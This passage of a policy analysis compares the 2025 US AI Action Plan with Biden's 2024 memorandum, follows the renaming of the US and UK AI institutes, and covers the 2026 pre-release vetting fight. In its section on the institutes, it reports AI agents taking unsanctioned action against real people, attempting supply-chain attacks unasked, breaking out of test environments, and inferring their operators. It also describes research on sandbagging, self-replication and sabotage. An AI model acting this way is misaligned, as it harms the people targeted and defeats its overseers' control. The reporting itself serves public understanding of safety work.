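The plan's frankest passage is about interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces a particular output. Control means keeping a system within the limits its operators set, and robustness means that it keeps working properly when someone tries to trick it. Officials conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain a model's output. The full passage is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*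 (2025), a copy of the plan in a database of AI policies.

The AI Action Plan recommended a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and an event at which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses. It also called for the subject to have priority in a future national research plan, though this was closer to a hope because that plan did not yet exist. The reason it gave for these measures was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. It did not mention that people might lose control of such a system.

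The AI Action Plan has a section on model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how reliably. It recommends guidelines to help federal agencies test the systems they use, research on how to measure AI, and a meeting of agencies and researchers at least twice a year. It also recommends investing in sites where researchers could try out new systems under realistic conditions, but doesn't specify an amount. The section's only recommendation on regulation is that regulators should, "over time", "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law.

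The plan's closest equivalent to the pre-release testing in Biden's memorandum is near the end, in the part on diplomacy and security. Officials wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They recommended that CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The recommendation is addressed to the government and does not require companies to do anything.

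The officials also argued for testing on the grounds that, because the United States is ahead, the risks in its own models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. On this reasoning, the lead offers some protection by providing early warning, though it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

The plan's strictest wording is on biosecurity. Its first recommendation in that section is to require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. Officials wanted the government to enforce this instead of "relying on voluntary attestation". If adopted, the requirement would bind laboratories and their suppliers, but not AI developers. It is also tougher than the corresponding part of the 2024 memorandum, which directed agencies to support the development of screening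 tools.

The plan's recommendations on incident response were aimed at system failures that disrupt essential services. Officials recommended adding AI to the standards and playbooks that cybersecurity teams follow, and requiring security officers in federal agencies to consult CAISI and other specialists where appropriate. They also proposed a centre where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats, and said agencies should "encourage" the sharing of information about vulnerabilities.

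The plan includes no dollar figure for any of the five items. Some of them could not happen without spending, so officials must have expected to find money somewhere, but they did not say where.

### The missing item

Biden's memorandum directed the American institute to test whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the building of other models with dangerous abilities. This item, the closest to loss of control, is missing from the plan's list of risks. The plan does use the words "malicious behavior", but in a passage that says CAISI should check foreign systems for hidden backdoors. That part of the plan covers people misusing American models, but it raises the possibility of a model misbehaving by itself only for adversaries' models.

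The omission was probably not an oversight, since the officials openly admitted that nobody understands these systems well. It also does not prevent the research, since a DARPA project on control could help with loss of control whatever its official purpose. But the plan does not instruct any agency to test American models for autonomy. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) granted that the plan identifies part of the problem of AI systems whose workings nobody can see, but objected that the plan does not address how more advanced AI would make the problem worse.

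The AI Action Plan recommended removing mentions of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

### The plan beside the memorandum

The October 2024 memorandum is the natural comparison, because it too combined American leadership with safety work.

| | Memorandum, October 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
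| Reason for leading | Losing the lead would harm national security and erode safety, human rights and democratic norms | The country with the largest AI ecosystem sets standards and gains economic and military benefits |
| Dangers named | Misuse and accidents: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; autonomous malicious behaviour; discrimination and loss of privacy | Misuse and theft: cyberattacks; biological, chemical, nuclear and other weapons; backdoors in foreign models; deepfakes; ideological bias; "unforeseen risks" |
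| Bodies tasked | US AI Safety Institute, Department of Energy, National Security Agency and others, often with deadlines | CAISI, Department of Energy, Department of Defense and others, without deadlines |
| Conditions on deployment | None for companies; risk checks and some prohibited uses for security agencies | None for companies; government should buy only "objective" language models |
| Provision for delay | None | None |

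The largest losses are in the rows on dangers and on bodies. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden ordered the institute to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, if companies cooperated, and to report to the president every year. The plan only recommends this kind of testing, and for fewer risks. Biden also told the institute to share its results, and any suitable remedies, with a developer before the model's release. Neither document came closer than this to delaying a release, and the developer could ignore the advice.

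The plan passes the first of the three tests in part, because officials named misuse as a danger but not loss of control. It also passes the second, though less clearly than the memorandum did, because officials assigned work to named agencies without ordering or funding it.

The plan fails the third test. In a passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, officials wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". This matters most for open-weight models because a developer cannot take them back once people have copies. Caleb Withers, one of the CNAS commentators, pointed out that a 2024 government report had declined to rule out future restrictions on such models, and he thought the plan arguably didn't rule them out either. Even so, the plan removed no American commitment to accept delay, because none existed.

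### Two readings of the plan

Some people who had pressed for safety measures were pleased with the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants more oversight of AI, had sent proposals to the administration. According to MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the plan included several of them, such as biosecurity, incident response, research on interpretability and control, and testing for national security risks. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* called the research on interpretability, control and robustness the heart of the plan and considered many of the plan's provisions part of a bipartisan consensus.

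There is some support for that last point. A background paper for a January 2026 hearing by the House Science Committee (2026) notes that many recommendations in an earlier House report match the plan, including advancing AI evaluations. The Democrat Ted Lieu had helped lead that report.

The comparison with the memorandum also supports this case in places. The 2024 memorandum only listed interpretability among topics that research "may include", whereas the plan has a section on it and proposes a DARPA programme. The plan's biosecurity item is also stricter than the memorandum's. Judged by the work alone, without the title and the talk of dominance, much of the safety half might seem to have survived a change of government that its supporters had reason to fear. A race title may even protect such work, because officials can defend the work as part of winning.

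The opposing case is that the safety items mainly support the use of AI. Officials wanted to understand AI systems so that the armed forces could use them to their "fullest potential", and most of the evaluation work would help agencies and industries adopt AI. The plan gives no guidance on what to do if a test gives a reason to hold back, and its first section lists ways to remove regulation. Raj Korpan, in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, saw a "troubling shift away from safe, accountable AI" towards rapid deployment by private companies. He also objected that the plan relies on the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, for testing sites and work on trustworthy AI, while the administration was "gutting" that agency.

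AEI, a conservative think tank, welcomed the plan's cuts to red tape, but its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability among the areas that might need more federal involvement. ARI had praised the plan for its attention to interpretability. The two positions are compatible if, as seems reasonable, a recommendation without a budget is a start but not much more.

Judging by the wording alone, the second reading better describes the plan's purpose, and the first better describes its content. None of the safety items could slow a release, and the AI Action Plan does not suggest that they should. But the items cover real dangers and assign agencies work to address them. "Narrowed" is therefore a better description than "dropped", at least if the agencies did that work.

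### From recommendations to orders

The administration acted first on the plan's items about speed. On the day it published the plan, Trump signed three orders to promote exports of American AI, speed up permits for data centres, and bar "woke AI" from the federal government. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists these with three more that followed in 2025, on childhood cancer research, AI for science and state laws. None of the six was mainly about interpretability, model testing, biosecurity or incident response.

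On 24 November, the White House issued its order on science, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It begins by stating that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and presents the mission as part of winning that race. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*, connected the mission to the plan's promise to build the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. The administration compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, the congressional advisory commission on China had used the same comparison for a programme to acquire AGI, but the purpose of Genesis was scientific discovery.

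On 2 June 2026, Trump issued the first order to deal mainly with one of the plan's safety subjects. It set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), described the Action Plan as having called for "examining and removing onerous regulations", although the plan's testing and biosecurity items were more relevant to the order.

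A list of orders gives an incomplete picture, because CAISI could evaluate models and DARPA could start a programme without the president signing anything new. Nobody seems to have published a full count of which recommendations agencies had carried out by late 2026, so the safety items may have fared better than the orders suggest. The orders do show which parts of the plan the president chose to sign into effect himself, and how soon.

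The government did not always follow the race half of the message either. In July officials had called for stronger export controls and said that denying advanced chips to adversaries was a matter of national security. By December the United States was allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent fee. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Trump's preemption executive order*, the H200 has roughly six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. The Commerce Secretary argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Critics at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that China would develop its own chips anyway and use the American ones in the meantime. If the critics were right, the government was giving up some of its lead for money and influence, which it had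 never offered to do for safety.

### The race argument against state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so in 2025 new legal duties on developers were most likely to come from the states. Republican senators led by Ted Cruz tried to add a ban on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill but failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn hesitated, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* (2025).

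The Action Plan was softer than the failed proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years. It said that federal money for AI should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS suspected that the administration wanted to use the money to achieve much the same effect as the ban. In December, supporters of a ban also failed to get one into the annual defence bill, and on the 11th Trump signed an order instead.

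The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relies on the race more directly than any of the earlier texts. The order states that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It argues that fifty different sets of state rules are cumbersome, especially for start-ups, so the federal government must act against the worst of them. It also gives two reasons unrelated to rivals: some state laws allegedly force ideological bias into AI models, and some reach beyond the state's borders.

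An executive order cannot cancel a state law, as the Center for AI Safety explained, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" laws, and states with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider whether they could give grants only to states that promised not to enforce their AI laws. Two advisers were to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

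That draft was not to override state laws on child safety, data centres, or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions were absent from a version of the order that circulated in November (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). They do not include laws against catastrophic risks, although the order allows for "other topics". At the time, New York's legislature had just sent its governor the RAISE Act, which would have made AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents or face large fines.

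The order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal standard for reporting and disclosure, and a defender could argue that such rules belong at the national level. But Trump did not have to adopt a standard, and the order calls for a national framework that is "minimally burdensome". John Davisson, quoted in *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation* (2025) by the privacy group EPIC, objected that the order contained no specific AI policy and identified no legal authority for overriding the states. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that Congress had rejected the idea twice.

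At the signing, Trump told reporters, "There's only going to be one winner," according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). He said that large investments were coming, but that companies could forget about them if they needed 50 approvals from 50 states. "China is unified because they have one vote and that's President Xi," he said, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025). He added that America had a different system but also had to be unified.

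Trump's main example does not fit the safety laws well. The Center for AI Safety described the RAISE Act as requiring published plans and incident reports, and a company can publish a plan without waiting for anyone's approval. Fifty different reporting rules would still cost companies money, particularly small ones. But the race argument depends on how many months of the lead such rules would use up, and neither Trump nor the order gave an estimate.

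Trump also said that the United States was "winning by a lot". In the 2024 message, a comfortable lead gave time for precautions, but Trump still thought the country could not risk state regulation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, called the contest "pass, fail". If second place is worth nothing, a government can never be far enough ahead to spend time on safety.

These last remarks come from Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control* (2025), an AI-assisted summary of the transcript. In the summary, a reporter also asks Trump whether he worries more about beating China or about AI's potential threat to humanity. "Both," he replied. "We're looking at that very strongly." He then talked about cancer research, the share of the economy that would soon depend on AI, and trillions of dollars of construction, before returning to China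 and saying that failing to act would be the greatest gift it had ever received.

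## What the renamed British and American institutes went on doing

The Action Plan gave much of its safety work to one small office, CAISI, which had been the US AI Safety Institute until seven weeks earlier. Britain had renamed its own institute in February 2025. By December 2026 both had worked under their new names for well over a year, long enough to compare what ministers announced with what the staff then did.

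### Kyle's announcement in Munich

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the new name was meant to reflect: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home office, the interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

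Officials said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle still promised that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Meyer (2025) disputed this in a Fortune article, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. He pointed out that the institute had looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in services such as transport, and had invited grant applications on those topics. Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told him that a range of harms might now go unaddressed.

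Meyer also thought that the institute no longer seemed to be studying the possibility of AI "running amok". This was a fair reading at the time, because every risk in the press release involves a person misusing AI, but it was soon out of date. On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which the governments in Paris had left out of their declaration, for its warning that without people to direct and check AI systems, risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He wrote that nobody yet knew how large these risks were, but that the country should not ignore them.

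According to the letter, the work on bias would go to other parts of Kyle's department, which were already running a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI and a programme on "AI assurance". The programme helps organizations check the AI systems they adopt. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

Kyle repeated most of this the same day in a written statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The statement comes closer to the complete 2024 message than anything the leaders said in Paris. He warned of AI systems that people no longer direct and said the institute would be "critical" to dealing with that danger. He ended by calling on the democratic world to rally together and keep its lead in AI. Much like Biden's memorandum, the statement named the danger but did not suggest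 that anyone might have to accept delay and give up part of that lead for safety.

He was less accurate about the past. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", but he also announced that others would now handle bias, which implies that the team had done some work on it before.

### The British institute since 2025

The AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its dated list of publications. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, according to its *About* page. Some of the hiring must have happened before the institute was renamed in February 2025, so the renaming can't explain all of the growth. But ministers would probably not have funded the institute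 at this level if they had wanted to wind its work down.

The British institute also kept testing models, and by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Its director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which fits the institute's new name, but his review lists both security and safety work. The security work included finding dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. Staff had also deepened their tests of alignment and built a way to detect early signs that a model could copy itself.

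That month the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overview of two years of results. The UK government's factsheet (2025) lists autonomous behaviour among the report's main subjects, along with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The report found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

The institute kept working on loss of control after its renaming, though the press release did not mention the subject. In August 2024, under the old name, it planned a series of "safety cases", structured arguments that a particular system is safe in a particular setting, and wanted them to focus on loss of control and autonomy. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the speech in Munich, it set out its approach to technical solutions "for misuse and loss of control". In April it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities a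 model would need to copy itself without human help, and a paper on AI control, the study of how to keep a system from doing harm even if it doesn't share its operators' aims.

The pace picked up in October 2025, when the institute released ControlArena, free software for running control experiments. In November it described alignment tests of three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased at the time. In December it reported on an exercise testing whether researchers can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Its 2026 publications include a benchmark for whether AI agents can break out of the closed computer environments used to test them, and an evaluation of whether models would sabotage safety research when asked to help with it. In April 2026, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into such an environment as an experiment.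 Despite their precautions, it worked out which organization was running it, inferred who its human operator was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Most of the institute's publications on control, alignment and sabotage therefore date from after the renaming. Better models probably explain part of this, since some of these experiments were impossible on the systems of early 2024. But the institute would not have assigned its growing staff to this work if it had dropped loss of control as a concern.

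It also paid others to do such research. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a fund the institute runs with partners, chose its first 60 projects, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million.

The institute's recent tests of cyberattacks have attracted the most attention, and cyberattacks are also the subject that best fits the word "security" in its name. In 2026 it found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations from start to finish.

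In the summer of 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October its researchers examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) without being asked to. The institute had also reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models. No criminal or spy was involved in either case, so these were safety failures that security tests revealed. The institute already had staff who studied misalignment and could investigate. Its own precautions had also failed in the summer incident, and it spent the autumn tightening them.

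The announcement seems to have changed the institute's publications very little, since none of the posts on its list is mainly about bias, before or after the renaming. The institute also continued its work on society. In April 2025 it awarded 20 grants for "systemic" safety under a programme that dated from before the renaming. Later it studied whether chatbots misinform voters and, with more than 76,000 participants, how AI persuades people. The second subject is close to the manipulation of public opinion, which Meyer had thought the institute would abandon.

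The British change was mainly a relabelling, though the institute now does somewhat less on bias and somewhat more on crime. It also has the same weakness it had in 2024. Companies give it access to unreleased models by agreement, and they still make the decisions about safety, which the institute describes itself as supporting.

### Lutnick's list

For some months in early 2025, the American institute's survival was in doubt. The American delegation had already left it out of its business in Paris, and in February the institute's supporters expected heavy staff cuts at its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive.

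At the end of May, two people familiar with the plans told Axios that the American institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, a name that included both halves of the 2024 message. A draft of the press release gave the office largely the same duties as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Five days later, on 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name without "safety", "security" or "leadership".

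Lutnick mostly explained what the office would stop doing. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. It is hard to see which standards he meant, because the institute's guidelines were voluntary, companies could refuse its tests, and Trump had already revoked the one legal duty to report test results.

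CAISI was to write guidelines for securing AI systems, help industry with voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers. It would also lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American and adversary systems, assess "the state of international AI competition", and look for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Abroad, it would guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and try to secure American dominance of international standards.

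Several of these duties were old. Under Biden's memorandum, the institute was already the main contact for developers and had to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks. FedScoop concluded that the administration was keeping the institute's core responsibilities. In *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Nextgov also expected guidance and testing to continue, with a lighter touch, but singled out the opposition to foreign regulation as new. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had wanted to work with allies on common rules for companies.

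The list omits autonomy, which Biden had told the institute to test. Lutnick did not forbid such tests, and "such as" leaves the list open, but "demonstrable" could limit them. Read strictly, the word covers only harms that somebody has already seen, and in June 2025 there were few clear cases of a system escaping its operators' control. Read loosely, it covers anything that testers can demonstrate in a laboratory, which would include much of the British institute's work with RepliBench at the time. An official could use the strict reading to avoid the subject, or return to it after a demonstration.

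CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation also creates a conflict of interest. If it reported a serious fault in an American model, European regulators would be quick to cite the finding, and CAISI would then have to argue that their rules were unnecessary. This could affect what CAISI chooses to publish even if everyone there acts in good faith.

### Chinese models and American silence

In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint tests of American models. After the renaming, most of the evaluations CAISI published were of Chinese models. According to NIST, it tested several DeepSeek models in 2025 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. It then tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that June. In July the two institutes again tested a model together, China's Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

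These tests are useful for safety because most of the models are open-weight and can't be recalled, so someone should know what they can do. They also serve the race, because officials can use them to see how far ahead the United States is. The clearest figure came from the British institute, which found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the closed models represent the American frontier, the American lead in cyber was about as long as the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner had thought might one day be necessary, and a delay of that length for precautions would have used up the whole lead.

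CAISI may have continued to test American models privately, since its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for that and the government began to review unreleased models in 2026. But in August 2026 members of Congress asked why the centre had suddenly stopped publicly releasing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

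The centre stopped publishing results about particular models, but guidance on methods continued to appear, so the story's claim that it "has stopped publishing its research" is slightly too broad. Earlier in 2026 NIST had published reports on the statistics of AI evaluations and on how to monitor systems after release, and the centre had announced an agreement to help the government test AI before buying it. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft advice about measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Such advice is useful to other testers, but nobody can learn from it whether a model they are using today is dangerous.

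Part of this output came directly from the Action Plan. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) cites the plan as the reason for it. The workshop covered not only attacks by outsiders but also harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Agencies therefore carried out at least one of the plan's safety items, and in a broader form than the plan described.

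### Ten million dollars and a second new name

CAISI did all this on a small budget. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of what the British institute receives, although nearly all the companies CAISI deals with are larger and closer to home. Its leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has filled in since then.

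In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would make the centre permanent in law and authorize $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" for the work the bill assigned and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment until someone could work out the right figure (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

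By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its word for artificial intelligence in general, including any AI system an agency might buy. Aschenbrenner's manuscript had used the word more narrowly, for AI far beyond human ability that people might fail to control. Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts found the government's term more aspirational than accurate.

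This second change was pure relabelling. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is Lutnick's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center's tests are still meant to focus on "demonstrable risks".

By then, however, AI agents had demonstrated loss of control by breaking out of several companies' tests that summer. In October the centre published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits or the human oversight their operator has set. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent. The officials draw the old distinction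 between safety and security: the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

The June 2025 change therefore narrowed the American office's safety work. The office kept its tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but its list of duties no longer included AI autonomy, and it gained a role in competing with China and resisting foreign rules. In 2026 it returned to loss of control, at least in its guidance, but it had too few people and too little money to do the work on American models that the British institute was doing.

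Two former government officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn of 2026 officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This change may matter more than the renaming. Critics feared that politicians might soften or bury the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

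### The network of institutes

The international network that linked the institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presented the change as a sign of the members' commitment to evidence, and the new name does describe their joint work. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for evaluating AI, which NIST also announced. The members met in Seoul in July to continue this work. The United States stayed in the network, although Lutnick's list had mentioned other countries mainly as rivals or as sources of regulation.

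British officials evidently still used the word "safety" when they described their work to friendly governments. In May 2026 the British institute signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute, and in June the British and German governments issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security".

### Does a security label protect safety work?

The new names arguably saved the institutes' work. By early 2025 "safety" had become a partisan word in Washington. Vance linked it to hand-wringing and to incumbents who wanted protection, and Lutnick spoke of censorship. This hostility was mostly directed at work that touched on speech and bias, which was a small share of what the staff did. A minister who gave up that work and called the rest security could keep the scientists, the tests and the access to companies. Security also has supporters in every party, and security ministries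 have large budgets and secret information that testers need.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said of the British institute's renaming that "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). When Lutnick announced the American change, Carson saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He added that lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority, and his approval depended on their doing so. Congress had not done this by late 2026.

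The opposite view is that a name signals priorities, which staff and budgets then follow. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, read Lutnick's statement as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. They conceded that security is easier to measure than safety, but thought it "potentially narrow", because safety also commits a government to look for harms nobody has measured yet. They also noted that OpenAI had asked the White House in March to make the institute a single "front door" to the government. Lutnick's statement did make CAISI industry's main point of contact, but that is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, since Biden had given the institute the same role. Their point about narrowness is stronger, because CAISI's published duties left out the risk that was hardest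 to measure for more than a year after they wrote.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had a different objection to the British change. She saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence. She welcomed the prospect that the institute would investigate the risks of such use, but warned that "under the banner of security" it might check systems superficially and then pass them as fit. She argued that testers need to be independent of the companies, and she had grounds for concern, because Britain had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the new name. The institute's publications since then don't support the fear of superficial checks. It has reported bad behaviour by the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, its two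 closest partners. But it depends on their goodwill to see those models early, and outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish.

If a security label only protects research, work that the label does not obviously cover should carry on much as before, but if the label sets priorities, that work should shrink. Such work grew in Britain, while in the United States it disappeared from the list of duties and came back only after real incidents. The first view therefore fits Britain and the second fits the United States, which suggests that the label was not the deciding factor in either country. The British institute had about eight times as much money as the American one, and its minister had told Parliament, ten days after the renaming, that the models themselves might be a danger. An American official who wanted to study the same danger in 2025 had neither that much money nor a political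 superior who had said the same.

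## How safety measures came back in 2026, and in what form

In 2025, American officials who worried about dangerous AI models had few examples to show sceptical superiors. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave access to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. In *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order*, Rebecca Grant describes the programme as an effort to secure critical software before AI could find and exploit its flaws.

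By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #170*, an issue of his AI newsletter. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine.

Bankers were among the first to worry, and calls for the government to vet powerful models followed, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). This may be why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gained so much influence over AI policy that spring. Hacking was also easier for this administration to discuss than loss of control. The Action Plan had already listed cyberattacks among the risks of powerful models, and officials could talk about hacking without using the word "safety".

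### The order Trump would not sign in May

The government was already testing some unreleased models. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department had announced agreements with leading developers for tests through CAISI. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) explained in their Lawfare article *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the order officials drafted in the spring would mostly have added coordination between agencies.

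Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether a new model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Both steps were voluntary, and the drafters added a clause stating that the order did not allow any kind of licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reported that others in the industry wanted the 90 days cut to 14.

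Some of Trump's supporters wanted a stricter order. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of five companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying in. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI "czar" who still advised it, had called Trump that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he reportedly warned that a voluntary review could harden into licensing, slow American development and let China take the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*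 (2026). One of Axios' sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives another explanation for the postponement, that several of the chief executives could not come at such short notice. Both may be true, but the text of the order also changed, which a scheduling problem would not have required.

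By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a president who believed he had a comfortable lead could have let companies voluntarily spend up to 90 days on one well-documented danger. Trump refused and gave the lead as his reason.

### What he signed on 2 June

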